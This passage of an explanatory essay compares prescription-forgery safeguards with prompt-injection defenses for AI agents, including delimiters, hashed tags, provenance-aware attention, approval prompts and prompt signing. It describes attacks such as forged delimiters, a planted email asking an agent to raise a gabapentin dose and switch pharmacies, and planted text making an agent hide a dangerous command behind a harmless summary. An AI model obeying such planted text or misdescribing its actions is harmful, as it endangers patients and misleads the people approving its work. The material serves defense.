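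The secure prescription forms may not explain the whole fall in forgeries, because far fewer people were taking zolpidem, and that alone could have reduced forgeries. Caillet, Rousselet and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of zolpidem use in France halved after secure prescription pads implementation*, found that the share of adults who received the drug dropped from 2.79% to 1.48%. They suspect that some doctors switched patients to zopiclone, a similar drug that needed less paperwork, and they cite a survey of pharmacies around Lyon where zopiclone sales rose by 17% to 18%.

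Forgers also still use secured forms. French pharmacists reported 2,890 suspicious prescriptions in 2024, according to CEIP-Addictovigilance's *Synthèse des résultats OSIAP 2024* (2026), and 14% were on secured forms. Only 2.6% involved stolen forms, while 89% appeared to have been made on a computer, photocopied or scanned. The survey does not show how many genuine prescriptions use secured forms or how many forgeries pharmacists missed, so the 14% is not a failure rate.

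France extended the requirement to tramadol and codeine in March 2025, and that change could be a better test. Tramadol appeared on 16.6% of the suspicious prescriptions in 2024. The latest national report on the drug, CEIP-Toulouse's *Enquete nationale d'addictovigilance concernant les spécialités à base de tramadol* (2026), covers only data from before the change.

### Marking text for a model

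A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, so developers have to mark where an email begins and ends. In 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed a family of techniques for doing this, called spotlighting. *RAISED* (2026) describes a simple version. Developers state in the system prompt that tool results will appear between « and », and that the model must not follow instructions inside them. Software then wraps every email or web page in those signs.

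Attackers can forge the markers around untrusted text. If an email contains its own », whatever follows appears to be outside the untrusted part. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes similar forgeries, in which planted text imitates the markers around a system prompt. Escaping, a standard remedy in web development, is the closest thing in text to paper that only approved printers can make. Software replaces special characters in outside text with harmless codes, so that only the software itself can produce a working marker.

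Markers give uneven protection even when nobody forges them. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tested several kinds on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Delimiters cut the success rate of planted instructions from 32.5% to 11.7% on one test, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Markers made of random characters lowered the rate on three tests but raised it from 17.2% to 26.6% on a fourth. Nasr and colleagues found that spotlighting held the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to about 1% but failed against attacks adapted to it.

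*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a proof that no marking can be enough by itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) treats a marking as a function m that turns a text x into a marked text m(x), and assumes that m never gives two different texts the same marked version. The original is then always recoverable. So for any model M that obeys a planted instruction in x, there is another model M′ with

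M′(m(x)) = M(x).

A model M′ can undo the marking and then do exactly what another model, M, would have done with the unmarked text. A model that obeys no instructions inside the marks is safe, but no marking scheme can guarantee that a model will behave this way. Similarly, the word VOID across a photocopied prescription doesn't help if the pharmacist fills it anyway.

### Hashed tags

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes tags that also carry a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes if the text does. Its contributors include staff of Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Cisco. Software puts each user request and tool result between tags that name its source and show its hash, and can reject text whose hash no longer matches. A standing instruction tells the model to treat tagged content as untrusted and, by default, not to follow instructions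 from tools.

The hash shows that nobody has changed the text since the software wrapped it, but it can't show whether anything was wrong before then. In an example from the proposal, an assistant fetches 1,337 emails for a weekly report, and one of them contains an order to forward material to an attacker. All the emails share a single tag with a single hash, which covers the planted order along with everything else.

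The assistant in the illustrative example notices the order and leaves it out, but Neelou and colleagues report no experiments. They acknowledge that models may interpret the standing instructions differently and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them.

### An origin signal inside the model

Other researchers use a mark that an attacker cannot type. *LTBD* (2026) marks the true boundaries between trusted and untrusted text with learned lists of numbers. Planted instructions that included look-alike tags, in five arrangements, worked almost no better than instructions without them. However, the model had seen the same five arrangements in training, so the test is weak evidence about new kinds of forgery.

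Zhang and colleagues go further and change how the model processes text. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers label every token with one of four "rings": ring 0 for the operator's system prompt, ring 1 for the model's own earlier output, ring 2 for the user's words and other trusted material, and ring 3 for untrusted outside text. The application assigns each label based on how the text arrived, so the text's wording can't change it.

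The label then affects attention, the step in which a model calculates how much each earlier token should influence the current one. Normally the score depends on the content of the two tokens, i and j. The new design adds a term that depends on their rings:

score(i, j) = content score(i, j) + B(ring of i, ring of j).

B starts at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative number when a token from the model or the user attends to untrusted text. Training then adjusts B. Because the model converts scores into weights with an exponential function, a B of −10 would shrink an untrusted token's weight relative to the others by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

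On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 32.5% to 0.7% on a test similar to the training data, and from between 17% and 24% to almost zero on three others. Attacks tuned with full access to the model's internals succeeded about half the time against the original model and less than 2% of the time against the new one. Some of the gain came from the training examples. A model trained on them without the new components did nearly as well on three of the tests, but 8.6% of planted instructions succeeded on the fourth. When the researchers kept the labels and switched off B, the success rate rose to between 68% and 90%, higher than with no defense.

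A large limitation of these results is that, in the training examples, the researchers labeled only the planted instruction as untrusted and left the surrounding document in the user's ring. Real software can detect that an email came from outside, but not which sentence in it is false. If it labels the whole email as untrusted, the model largely ignores the email. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate text in ring 3 as thoroughly as it suppresses an attack. They found that the model still answered general requests about as well as before, but those requests do not test whether it can use an untrusted email.

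### Marks in the refill inbox

Clinics and states give special pads to people they trust, so a forger tries to obtain one. An agent's software adds a source tag to everything that comes in, so an attacker tries to remove it. Neither the pad nor the tag identifies the writer. A thief can fill in a stolen California form, and its serial number will look valid until someone reports the loss. Similarly, the tag "email" is accurate both for a message from the clinic's medical director and for a stranger's imitation of one.

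In the refill inbox, delimiters would close one gap that a ranking of instructions leaves open. An agent that obeys no instruction between the delimiters would ignore the email's request to switch pharmacies, even though the system prompt does not forbid the switch, along with the request for more gabapentin. The agent would also ignore the director's order, even if the order were real.

The other messages in the inbox are also a problem, because patients are making requests too. The agent has to treat "please renew my tablets" as a reason to do what the nurse asked, and "please send them across town" as an instruction to disregard, although both arrive under the same tag and patients do sometimes change pharmacies. The wording may not help it decide. *PARSE* (2026) warns that delimiters give a model no signal when planted text imitates the surrounding professional documents.

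With hashed tags, the clinic could tell if someone changed the dose after the email reached the agent's software, but not if someone changed it on the way there, because the hash would match the altered dose.

With a Provenance-Aware Transformer, the clinic would have to put email in either the trusted or the untrusted ring. The agent could barely read the forty messages it is supposed to handle if they were untrusted, but if email were trusted, a forged message would get the same treatment as the real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing outside material into trusted and untrusted rings, but to sort the director's email this way, the clinic would first need some other proof of who sent it, such as a cryptographic signature.

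## The view that the supposed author should be asked

A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can phone the doctor named on it and ask whether they wrote it. The quality of a forgery then matters much less, because even a perfect copy fails if the doctor denies writing it. Regulators trust this check enough to accept it in place of tamper-resistant paper. If a Medicaid prescription lacks one of the three required kinds of tamper resistance, the pharmacist has to call the prescriber, and according to CMS, a documented spoken confirmation satisfies the requirement.

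Many AI agents also ask before they send a message or change a record. But they usually ask the user, who may not know who wrote the text that prompted the action.

### An emergency order by telephone

US law relies on a callback most openly when a doctor orders a Schedule II drug by phone, for example for a patient in severe pain at home on a Sunday when the doctor is away from the office. eCFR's *Definition of emergency situation* requires the prescriber to determine that the patient needs the drug immediately, that no suitable alternative exists, including drugs outside Schedule II, and that a written prescription cannot reasonably reach the pharmacist before the drug is dispensed. The last condition may be hard to meet if the doctor can sign an electronic prescription on a phone.

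The Drug Enforcement Administration then requires these steps:

1. The prescriber speaks to the pharmacist personally. A nurse or secretary may not phone in the order, even in an emergency.
2. The pharmacist writes the order down at once, with everything a prescription needs except the signature.
3. A pharmacist who does not know the prescriber makes a reasonable effort to establish that the order came from a registered one.
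4. The pharmacist supplies only enough for the emergency.
5. Within seven days, the prescriber delivers or mails a signed prescription marked "Authorization for Emergency Dispensing", with the date of the call. The pharmacist attaches it to the written note.
6. If no prescription arrives, the pharmacist notifies the DEA. A pharmacist who fails to do so loses the legal authority to have supplied the drug without a written prescription.

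An impostor who gets past the third step receives only a few days' supply, and the missing prescription should reveal the fraud soon afterwards. Some states set a shorter deadline for the signed prescription. The South Carolina Department of Public Health gives the prescriber 72 hours to send it instead of seven days. PharMerica's *Emergency CII Controlled Substance Dispensing* (2024), a guide from a company that supplies long-term care homes, describes a reminder after three days if the signed copy hasn't come. It also warns that the pharmacy cannot accept more emergency phone orders from a prescriber who still hasn't sent the signed copy for an earlier one.

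### The number in the telephone directory

The regulation gives a callback "using his phone number as listed in the telephone directory" as one example of a reasonable effort to identify an unknown prescriber. The callback is optional, because the pharmacist may make "other good faith efforts" instead. The callback wording appears in both the current regulation and a 2009 copy, DEA's *Section 1306.11 Requirement of prescription*, though PharMerica's abridged summary omits it. According to the State of Connecticut's *Are oral prescriptions for controlled substances still permitted for Schedule II medications?*, that state has a firmer rule, under which the pharmacist must either know the prescriber or confirm who it is.

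A pharmacist who read only the shortened version might phone the number the caller had just given. That call would be almost useless, because the forger or an accomplice would answer and confirm anything.

The size of the difference follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds:

odds of forgery after a "yes" = odds before × P(yes | forged) / P(yes | genuine).

If forgers can choose the number the pharmacist calls, a "yes" is almost certain whether the order is forged or real, so it barely changes the odds of forgery. Those odds start at 1 to 19 under the earlier assumption that one in 20 late-Saturday oxycodone orders is forged. Calling an independent number takes the same few minutes. If forgers can arrange a false answer there only 2% of the time, and real doctors always confirm their own orders, a "yes" lowers the odds to 1 to 950.

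Caller ID is no substitute for calling the clinic back. Therapeutic Research Center's *Protect Your Pharmacy From the Next Scam* warns that software can make a different name and number appear on the pharmacy's phone. A forger can therefore appear to be calling from the clinic, but a pharmacist who hangs up and dials the clinic will still reach it, unless a criminal has taken over the doctor's line. One way to do that is SIM swapping, which moves a phone number to the criminal's own device.

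### A fake clinic in Berlin

Few pharmacists now keep a printed telephone directory. CPhM tells them to use verified contact information but doesn't say how to verify it. The Maryland Department of Health's *Compromised Prescribing Credentials* advises pharmacists to look up the number with a search engine and in the prescriber database on the pharmacy's computer. It also advises them not to call the number on the prescription until a search has confirmed it.

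In September 2026, Apotheke Adhoc's *Hochpreiser-Rezepte*, a German trade report on forged prescriptions for expensive drugs, described a case in Berlin. The forgers faked both the prescription and the website of the supposed doctor's clinic, so looking up the clinic with a search engine would not expose the fraud. Anyone who phoned the clinic reached a woman who confirmed that she had prescribed the drug. The criminal police are investigating.

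A pharmacist who searched for this clinic could find a website with the same number as the prescription, but the match would not be proof, because the same people wrote both. A forger could not easily add a page to the old directory, which a phone company compiled, but anyone can put up a website in an afternoon, and AI tools have made a convincing one easier to produce. The prescriber database is a better source if someone checked the number before entering it and the forger cannot edit the entry. An old prescription from the same doctor, already on file at the pharmacy, may also have the right number.

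### Cloned voices

The Berlin forgers did not need to imitate a particular voice, because a pharmacist who has never spoken to a doctor has no remembered voice to compare with the caller's. A pharmacist who knows the doctor can treat a familiar voice as part of the evidence, but software can now copy a voice from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time.

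Voice cloning weakens the emergency rule where its drafters probably thought it was safe. The rule requires the pharmacist to make an effort to identify the caller only if the prescriber is "not known to the pharmacist". A pharmacist who mistakes a cloned voice for a doctor they know may therefore skip the callback, which makes the best-known doctors in town the most useful to imitate.

The best-documented frauds of this kind come from company finance. In early 2024, according to Hong Kong police, an employee of a multinational company, later named as the engineering firm Arup, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. A video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues reassured the employee, who then sent about $25 million to the criminals. The employee had sought a second source, as a careful pharmacist would, but the criminals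 had set up the call.

Bloomberg reported that a caller who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asked another Ferrari executive for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A shared secret can work when there is no time to call back, but most pharmacists do not have one with most doctors.

### Calling back and reading back

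Hospitals also use a telephone check called a read-back, which is easy to confuse with a callback. The person who takes a spoken order writes it down and reads it aloud, and the speaker confirms or corrects it. This catches mishearings, such as "fifteen" for "fifty" or one drug name for a similar one. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger et al., 2004), laboratory staff asked for a read-back in 822 calls and found errors in 3.5% of them, which they could then correct.

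A read-back checks that an instruction was heard correctly but doesn't verify who is speaking. An impostor who orders 50 tablets will confirm 50. A callback can confirm the prescriber but miss an alteration if the pharmacist asks only "Did you write a prescription for this patient?" A doctor who wrote one for 10 tablets will truthfully say yes, and the patient who changed the 10 to 40 will leave with 40. The pharmacist therefore has to call an independently obtained number and read out the drug, strength, quantity and directions.

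### Nurses who took orders by telephone

Two experiments tested whether nurses would question a dangerous order from someone on the phone. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man call 22 nurses on evening shifts. He gave his name as Dr. Smith, which none of them knew, and asked for 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten for a patient. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the order when he arrived in about ten minutes. The researchers had placed the drug, which was harmless, on the ward. Its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by phone.

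Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses and 21 student nurses, ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would refuse. Nearly everyone asked expected to be more careful than the nurses on duty had been.

Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, got a very different result. A caller who gave the name of a surgeon at the hospital ordered about three times the usual dose of Valium, a brand of diazepam that the nurses knew well. The nurses could talk to colleagues as they normally would, and only two of the 18 were ready to give the drug as ordered.

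The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop from 95% to 11% is too large to be due to chance. Rank and Jacobson attribute the drop to the two conditions they changed. A nurse who knows Valium can recognize a wrong dose without relying on a label, and one with colleagues nearby can ask whether they agree. The experiment changed both conditions together, so it can't separate their effects, and nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors over the eleven years.

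Neither study measured how well nurses detect impostors. The nurses in 1977 could object to the excessive dose. If the false surgeon had ordered a normal amount of Valium, far more of them might have given it, and calling the real surgeon would have been the only protection. Hofling's caller also proposed the arrangement that the emergency rule allows, with the drug given first and the order signed later, but without the callback or the limit on quantity.

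### Asking the user before an action

In the usual design for AI agents, the software holds the model's tool call and shows the user the proposed action in a dialog box, with buttons to approve or reject it. The tool runs only if the user approves. A stranger who plants text in a web page can influence what the agent proposes but cannot approve it.

When the software asks the user whether to act, the answer settles *authorization*, provided the user is entitled to decide. It does little to establish *authenticity*. A nurse who approves a dose change because the email seems to come from the medical director has not verified that the director sent it. A pharmacist would likewise learn little about where a prescription came from by asking another customer whether it looked all right.

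The check also depends on people reading the requests. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble.

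Users who approve 93% of requests are not necessarily careless. If one request in 2,000 came from an attacker, a user who rejected every attack and approved everything else would approve 99.95%. The relevant measure is the share of harmful requests that users reject, which companies rarely publish. Clinics face the same problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and high doses. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, which is how people learn to click past the relevant ones.

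There is less evidence on whether people notice planted instructions. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) tested six agents and 39 people on web pages with hostile text hidden in places like the fine print. The people also fell for many of the attacks, although they were viewing the pages themselves, not approval requests. A clinic could test its staff more directly by occasionally inserting fake bad requests, which the software would never carry out, and counting how many the staff approve.

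To deal with fatigue, Anthropic let a second model decide many of the requests. This model let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. That may be better than a tired person would do, but the second model is another detector, and an attacker can experiment against it.

### What the confirmation has to show

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if the agent describes its own request. An email that gets an agent to change a dose can also get it to call the change a routine renewal. Checkmarx, a software security company, demonstrated a version of this in *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* (2025). Planted text led a programming agent to surround a dangerous command with a long, harmless-looking message. This pushed the command off the screen, so the user saw only the harmless part and the question at the end.

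Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose that software check an agent's account of an action against facts the agent cannot change. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields, including the tool, the record it will affect, the amount, the destination, the risk, and any untrusted text the agent relied on. A server compares the form with its own records of what the user asked for, what the rules allow, and what the tool call contains. The agent may add a prose summary, but the summary cannot authorize an action.

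For a quantity such as a dose, the server requires

amount in the tool call ≤ amount the agent declared ≤ amount the user's request permits.

An agent that declares 300 milligrams and sends 800 fails the first comparison. One that openly declares 800 when the request permits 300 fails the second. Each check leads to one of three decisions, which the server ranks as allow < review < deny, and the strictest one wins:

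final decision = max(ordinary permissions, check of the agent's account, controls on the action).

The server takes the maximum, so a persuasive explanation can never loosen a decision the other two have made. A missing fact counts as unknown, never as a match, and leads to review.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction between the agent's account and the facts. They compared four levels of checking.

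| What the server checks | Serious contradictions allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Only that the agent gave some reason in prose | 60 |
| That the form is complete and in the right format | 55 |
| That the form also matches the tool call | 35 |
| That the form matches all the server's facts | 0 |

The zero shows only that the program does what its designers specified, since the scenarios and the checker follow the same rules. The first and third rows are more useful. Requiring a reason in prose stopped only the actions that already needed review because the tool was risky. Checking that the form matched the tool call still let through more than a third of the contradictions, because an agent can accurately describe an action that nobody asked for.

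Models also had trouble with the form. In a trial with four openly available models, the forms led to the intended decision in 70 of 96 first attempts and in 65 of 96 after the models received feedback on their errors. A clinic that used such a system might therefore give its staff extra reviews and add to the fatigue.

When the decision is "review", the server saves the action as a draft. Zhu and Wang require it to fetch all the facts again after a person approves the draft and before anything happens, since the user's request or the patient's record may have changed in the meantime. They did not test that later step, or whether reviewers understand what they see. But the design suggests a rule for the screen itself, which is that software should fill it in from the actual tool call and the existing record. For the gabapentin request in the refill inbox, the nurse would see something like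 this:

| | On record | In the order the agent would send |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 300 mg, three times a day | 800 mg, three times a day |
| Daily total | 900 mg | 2,400 mg |
| Pharmacy | The patient's usual one | A different one, across town |
| Source of the changes | | An email in the medical director's name, sender not confirmed |

The agent's summary might have been "Renew gabapentin as the director requested". That is true, and the nurse would probably approve it, but it omits the email's request to send later renewals across town. If the agent would carry out that request by changing the patient's record, the change needs its own line and its own approval so that the nurse doesn't agree to it unknowingly.

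### Whom an agent can call

A prescription names a doctor, and a pharmacist can check that name against state and DEA records. Most of the text an agent reads has no author who can be checked this way. If a web page contains the sentence "forward this file to the address below", the agent can look up its author only on the same website, if at all. Even if a stranger confirmed that he wrote the sentence, he would have no right to give the agent orders. The agent can use such text as information, but should take instructions about it from its user.

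A callback is useful when a message is attributed to someone who has authority and whom the clinic can reach by another route. In the refill inbox example, the nurse or the agent's software could contact the medical director through the internal staff directory. A reply to the email would go to whoever sent it, and the phone number in the signature could be false, like one on a forged prescription pad. If the clinic suspects that someone has broken into the director's email account, a phone call or a visit to the director's office is safer, because even a new message to the correct address could reach the intruder.

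Software, rather than the model, should look up the contact details, because planted text could cause the model to use a different number. The details also have to be older than the request. But if the agent can edit the directory, an attacker could send one email asking it to update the director's phone number, wait a week, and then send the dose change, so that the confirmation call goes to the attacker.

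The director's answer also needs to come back through a reliable channel. If the director replies by email, the reply is one more piece of text in the model's input, and anyone might have written it. The director could instead log in and approve the specific change on a screen like the nurse's, or tell the nurse, who enters it.

The director may be the wrong person to ask about part of the message. If the clinic leaves dose changes to the patient's own doctor, that doctor has to decide about the 800 milligrams, and the director's "yes" proves only that the director wrote the email. The patient can say whether they want to switch pharmacies, if called at a phone number that was in the record before the email arrived.

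None of this is practical for all forty messages. Most ask for a medicine that is due, at the recorded dose, from the usual pharmacy, and the nurse has already asked the agent to handle those. The clinic can reserve calls for requests that would change a dose, drug, pharmacy or phone number, so that staff have few enough to read each one. If the patient's renewal is due while the gabapentin question is still open, the agent can borrow from the emergency rule and send a few days' supply at 300 milligrams to the usual pharmacy.

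## The view that only signed electronic instructions should count

A callback takes several minutes and needs someone to answer the phone, so nobody can make one for every prescription or email. Software can check a digital signature in less than a thousandth of a second without contacting the author, so it can check every instruction that arrives. On the strictest view, pharmacies and AI agents should therefore act only on signed instructions.

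A digital signature depends on two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message m, software calculates its hash, H(m), and combines that with the private key:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m)).

Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the message. If someone changes 30 tablets to 80, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. As long as the method is sound, nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone signed the message with that private key and that the message has not changed since. It doesn't show who used the key, which much of the DEA's procedure for electronic prescriptions is meant to establish.

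### How a doctor gets permission to sign

Suppose a doctor in a small practice wants to send the same order for thirty diazepam tablets electronically. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart C—Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), a government-approved company must first confirm who she is, either in person or remotely. In person, the company compares her with her government photo ID and checks her details with the agency that issued it or with a credit bureau. It then issues her credential through two channels, such as email and post, so that a thief who can read her email cannot activate it. When the DEA (2010) published these rules, some suppliers of prescribing software let people enroll online without checking who they were.

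The doctor's credential must combine two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a smart card or a device that generates one-time codes; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. Any device must be separate from the computer she is signing in to, and a fingerprint system may wrongly accept no more than one in 1,000 attempts by other people. The DEA rejected passwords alone because clinic staff share computers and can watch each other type. In a small practice, they might also guess a password based on the name of the doctor's child or favorite team. The DEA also rejected printed code cards because someone could copy one without the doctor noticing, whereas she would probably notice if her smart card were stolen.

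She still can't sign. Someone at the practice must check that her DEA registration and state license are current. One person then adds her name to the software's list of signers, and a second person, who must be a registered prescriber, approves the entry with their own credential. Because of this rule, which the DEA calls separation of duties, neither an office manager nor the company that issued her credential can add a signer alone. If her registration lapses or she leaves, the practice must remove her permission to sign on the day it finds out.

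### From draft to signature

The doctor or a nurse can enter the diazepam order. The software then shows the doctor the date, the patient's name, the drug, strength, form, quantity, directions and refills, and her own name, address and DEA number. She marks the order as ready to sign. If anyone then changes a required detail, she has to review the order and mark it again. Completing the two-factor check counts as her signature. The details stay on the screen while she does this, beside a notice that she is about to legally sign the order.

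The DEA originally proposed letting doctors sign for several patients at once. Some commenters warned that a doctor might miss a fraudulent order in a long list, so the DEA limited each signature to one patient. It also dropped a proposed click to confirm that the doctor had read the details, after commenters predicted that doctors would click without reading. Developers of AI agents have since had the same problem with users who approve nearly every request.

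The software adds the date and time, signs everything that federal rules require on a controlled-substance prescription, and stores the signed copy. Any later change to those details cancels the order. But the signature doesn't have to cover the choice of pharmacy. According to DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A*, some doctors prefer to sign before their staff add the pharmacy and insurance details. A dishonest employee could therefore send a correctly signed order to a pharmacy where an accomplice is waiting.

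### What the pharmacy can verify

The order usually passes through the computers of three to five intermediaries on its way to the pharmacy. Some of them convert it from one version of the standard prescription format to another. Intermediaries are allowed to change the format but not the content, and they are not allowed to turn the order into a fax.

The doctor's signing method determines what the pharmacy can verify. In the simpler method, she has no signing key. When she completes the two-factor check, the prescribing software signs the stored copy with its own key. The pharmacy receives the order with a field, which can be a single character, indicating that she signed it. The pharmacy's software checks this field or shows it to the pharmacist. Either the pharmacy or the last intermediary then signs the order as it arrived.

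With this method the pharmacist has no mathematical proof that the doctor signed. A criminal working for an intermediary could insert a false order and fill in the field. The DEA decided not to regulate transmission, because doctors and pharmacies cannot control which intermediaries carry an order. It acknowledged that signing a copy at each end would not prevent tampering in between, but investigators can compare the two copies to work out where a change occurred, which protects an innocent doctor or pharmacist.

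In the other method, the doctor has her own private key, which she keeps on a token, and a certificate from an approved authority that links the key to her. If the order arrives with her signature, the pharmacy's software can verify it and check that the authority has not revoked the certificate. Federal health agencies already used this method, and the DEA made it available to everyone. However, a signature covers an exact sequence of characters, so it can break when the intermediaries convert the order to another format. The rules therefore also allow the order to be sent without her signature, in which case the pharmacy again has only the field to rely on.

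| | Software signs after the doctor's two-factor check | Doctor signs with her own key and sends the signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the pharmacy receives | The order and a field marked "signed" | The order and her signature |
| What it can verify on arrival | That the field is filled in | That her key signed these exact details |
| Whom it has to trust | The prescribing software and every intermediary | The certificate authority, and the doctor to guard her token |
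| Evidence in a later dispute | Signed copies from the two ends | The signature itself |

The DEA also points out that electronic orders lack many of the signs that give away a paper forgery. They have no handwriting to compare, and drop-down menus prevent misspelled drug names and odd units. A criminal can also send false orders to many pharmacies very quickly.

The prescribing software and the pharmacy software must therefore log who created, changed or deleted an order, and must search the log for suspicious events every day. If a practice or pharmacy finds that someone may have compromised its prescription records, it must tell the DEA within one business day. The doctor also receives a monthly list of the controlled substances prescribed in her name. She doesn't have to read it, but if she discovers an order she never signed, she must report it within one business day.

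She has the same deadline for reporting a lost token to the people who manage signing access, who must then cut off her access immediately. If she doesn't report it in time, the DEA may hold her responsible for whatever someone else signs with it. The deadline starts when she discovers the loss, so it does little against a theft she doesn't notice.

An outside auditor must examine the software before anyone uses it for controlled substances, and again at least every two years. If a doctor signs an order while a required function, such as the audit log, is switched off, the order is invalid even if the doctor and the details are genuine.

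### Drafting an order without the power to sign it

As with a paper prescription, the nurse who typed the diazepam order may not sign it, because only the doctor may decide that the patient needs the drug. The DEA specifically bars nurses from using a doctor's credential, including in nursing homes, where they handle many of the orders. A doctor who signs a draft that contains a mistake is responsible for the mistake.

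The same division of labor would suit an AI agent. The agent could look up the patient, fill in the order and point out a possible drug interaction, but the doctor would sign. The agent would have to be unable to use the doctor's credential. A fingerprint or a separate device helps, because an agent that controls a web browser might be able to use a saved password. The software should also lock the draft once the doctor marks it as ready, so the agent can't change the dose between the review and the signature.

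The doctor still has to read the draft. The DEA wanted a review screen partly to catch slips, such as choosing the wrong patient or drug from a menu. A misled agent's error could be harder to catch, because the dose might be plausible and the planted text might have supplied a reason for it.

### Cancelling a signed order

A signature stays mathematically valid after the doctor changes her mind. If she stops a patient's oxycodone on Tuesday, the order she signed on Monday is still authentic and unaltered, and the pharmacy will fill it unless someone tells it not to. At many clinics, staff used to have to phone or fax the pharmacy to cancel an order, and they often didn't get around to it.

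CancelRx is an electronic message that cancels an electronic prescription. It travels through the same network as the prescription and carries the prescription's identifier, so the pharmacy's software can find the prescription and stop it. If the software finds no match, pharmacy staff look for the prescription themselves. If the network cannot deliver the message, it alerts the clinic, and someone there contacts the pharmacy.

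Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, studied UW Health, a Wisconsin health system that introduced CancelRx in October 2017. They compared the 12 months before the change with the 12 months after it, excluding a four-week settling-in period. Clinics stopped 49,129 prescriptions for opioids, benzodiazepines and stimulants in that time. The researchers counted a cancellation as successful if the pharmacy's records also showed the drug as stopped within 72 hours.

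They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the weeks before a change and another to the weeks after it. In simplified form,

success rate in week t = a + b × t + c × (1 if CancelRx is running, otherwise 0) + d × (weeks since CancelRx began).

Here b is the earlier trend, c is the sudden jump and d is the change in trend. The model also adjusts for the number of prescriptions stopped each week. Before CancelRx, the success rate was rising by about half a percentage point a week and had reached about 30%. The estimated jump was 77.7 percentage points, and the rate then stayed level for a year. Because 30 and 77.7 add up to more than 100, the 77.7 is best read as a straight-line model's estimate, not the exact difference between one week and the next. The average delay also fell, from about 27 hours to the same day.

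UW Health had been introducing electronic prescribing for controlled substances, Wisconsin had begun to require checks of its prescription database, and the US government declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency in the same month CancelRx started. These events may explain some of the gradual rise beforehand, but they are unlikely to have caused such a sudden jump. A more serious limitation is that the pharmacies belonged to the same health system as the clinics and could see patients' records. Pharmacies elsewhere might do worse. The study also measured only whether the pharmacy's records showed the cancellation, not how many patients kept receiving drugs their doctors had stopped.

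Watterson and colleagues describe a trick in which a patient asks the doctor to send an order to one pharmacy, where a friend is waiting to collect it. The patient then claims to have changed their mind and asks for a second order at another pharmacy. Both orders are validly signed, and even a fast cancellation may arrive after the friend has left with the first bottle.

### The case for signing an agent's instructions

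The strongest argument for signed prompts is that an attacker cannot get around a signature by choosing better words. Repeated tries eventually defeat many detectors and trained models, but the chance of guessing a valid signature is so small that even 500 million tries make no practical difference. A signature can also tell apart two messages with identical wording, such as a real email from the medical director and a stranger's copy of it.

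Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?* compares a prompt to a program, since both can make a computer take actions. Windows already warns users when a program has no valid signature from a known publisher, but most agents accept instructions without any such check. Keyfactor proposes that an organization sign an agent's instructions on a central server, which would first check that the requester is allowed to issue that kind of instruction. Before the agent starts, software would verify the signature, the certificate and the time of signing.

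The time matters because an attacker can copy a signed instruction and send it again. Repeating an instruction to fetch the next task may be harmless, but repeating an order to transfer money is not. Keyfactor suggests accepting signatures for seconds or minutes in a live session, and for up to several hours in a batch job. An attacker could still resend the order within that limit, so the software also needs to give each instruction a unique number and refuse to act on the same number twice.

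Keyfactor sells signing software, so it has a commercial reason to recommend signatures widely. All the same, its test for what is worth signing excludes most of what an agent reads. An instruction should meet three conditions:

- someone writes it in a separate step, before the agent carries it out;
- it has an identifiable issuer with the authority to give it;
- an unauthorized version could do meaningful harm.

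System prompts, task descriptions, lists of permitted tools and human approvals pass this test. Keyfactor leaves out users' live chat messages, web pages and other retrieved text, tool results, and the model's own output. It acknowledges that a signature does not prove an instruction is safe.

For the refill inbox, the clinic could sign the system prompt and any standing order from the medical director. The nurse's request to clear the inbox is a live message, so the clinic would rely on her login to authenticate it. The patients' emails would be unsigned. Tretyakov (2026), in *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents*, proposes checking signatures before text enters the model's context. If the clinic applied that check to all text, its agent would be very hard to deceive by email, but it could no longer read the patients' requests.

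### Requests that can only become stricter

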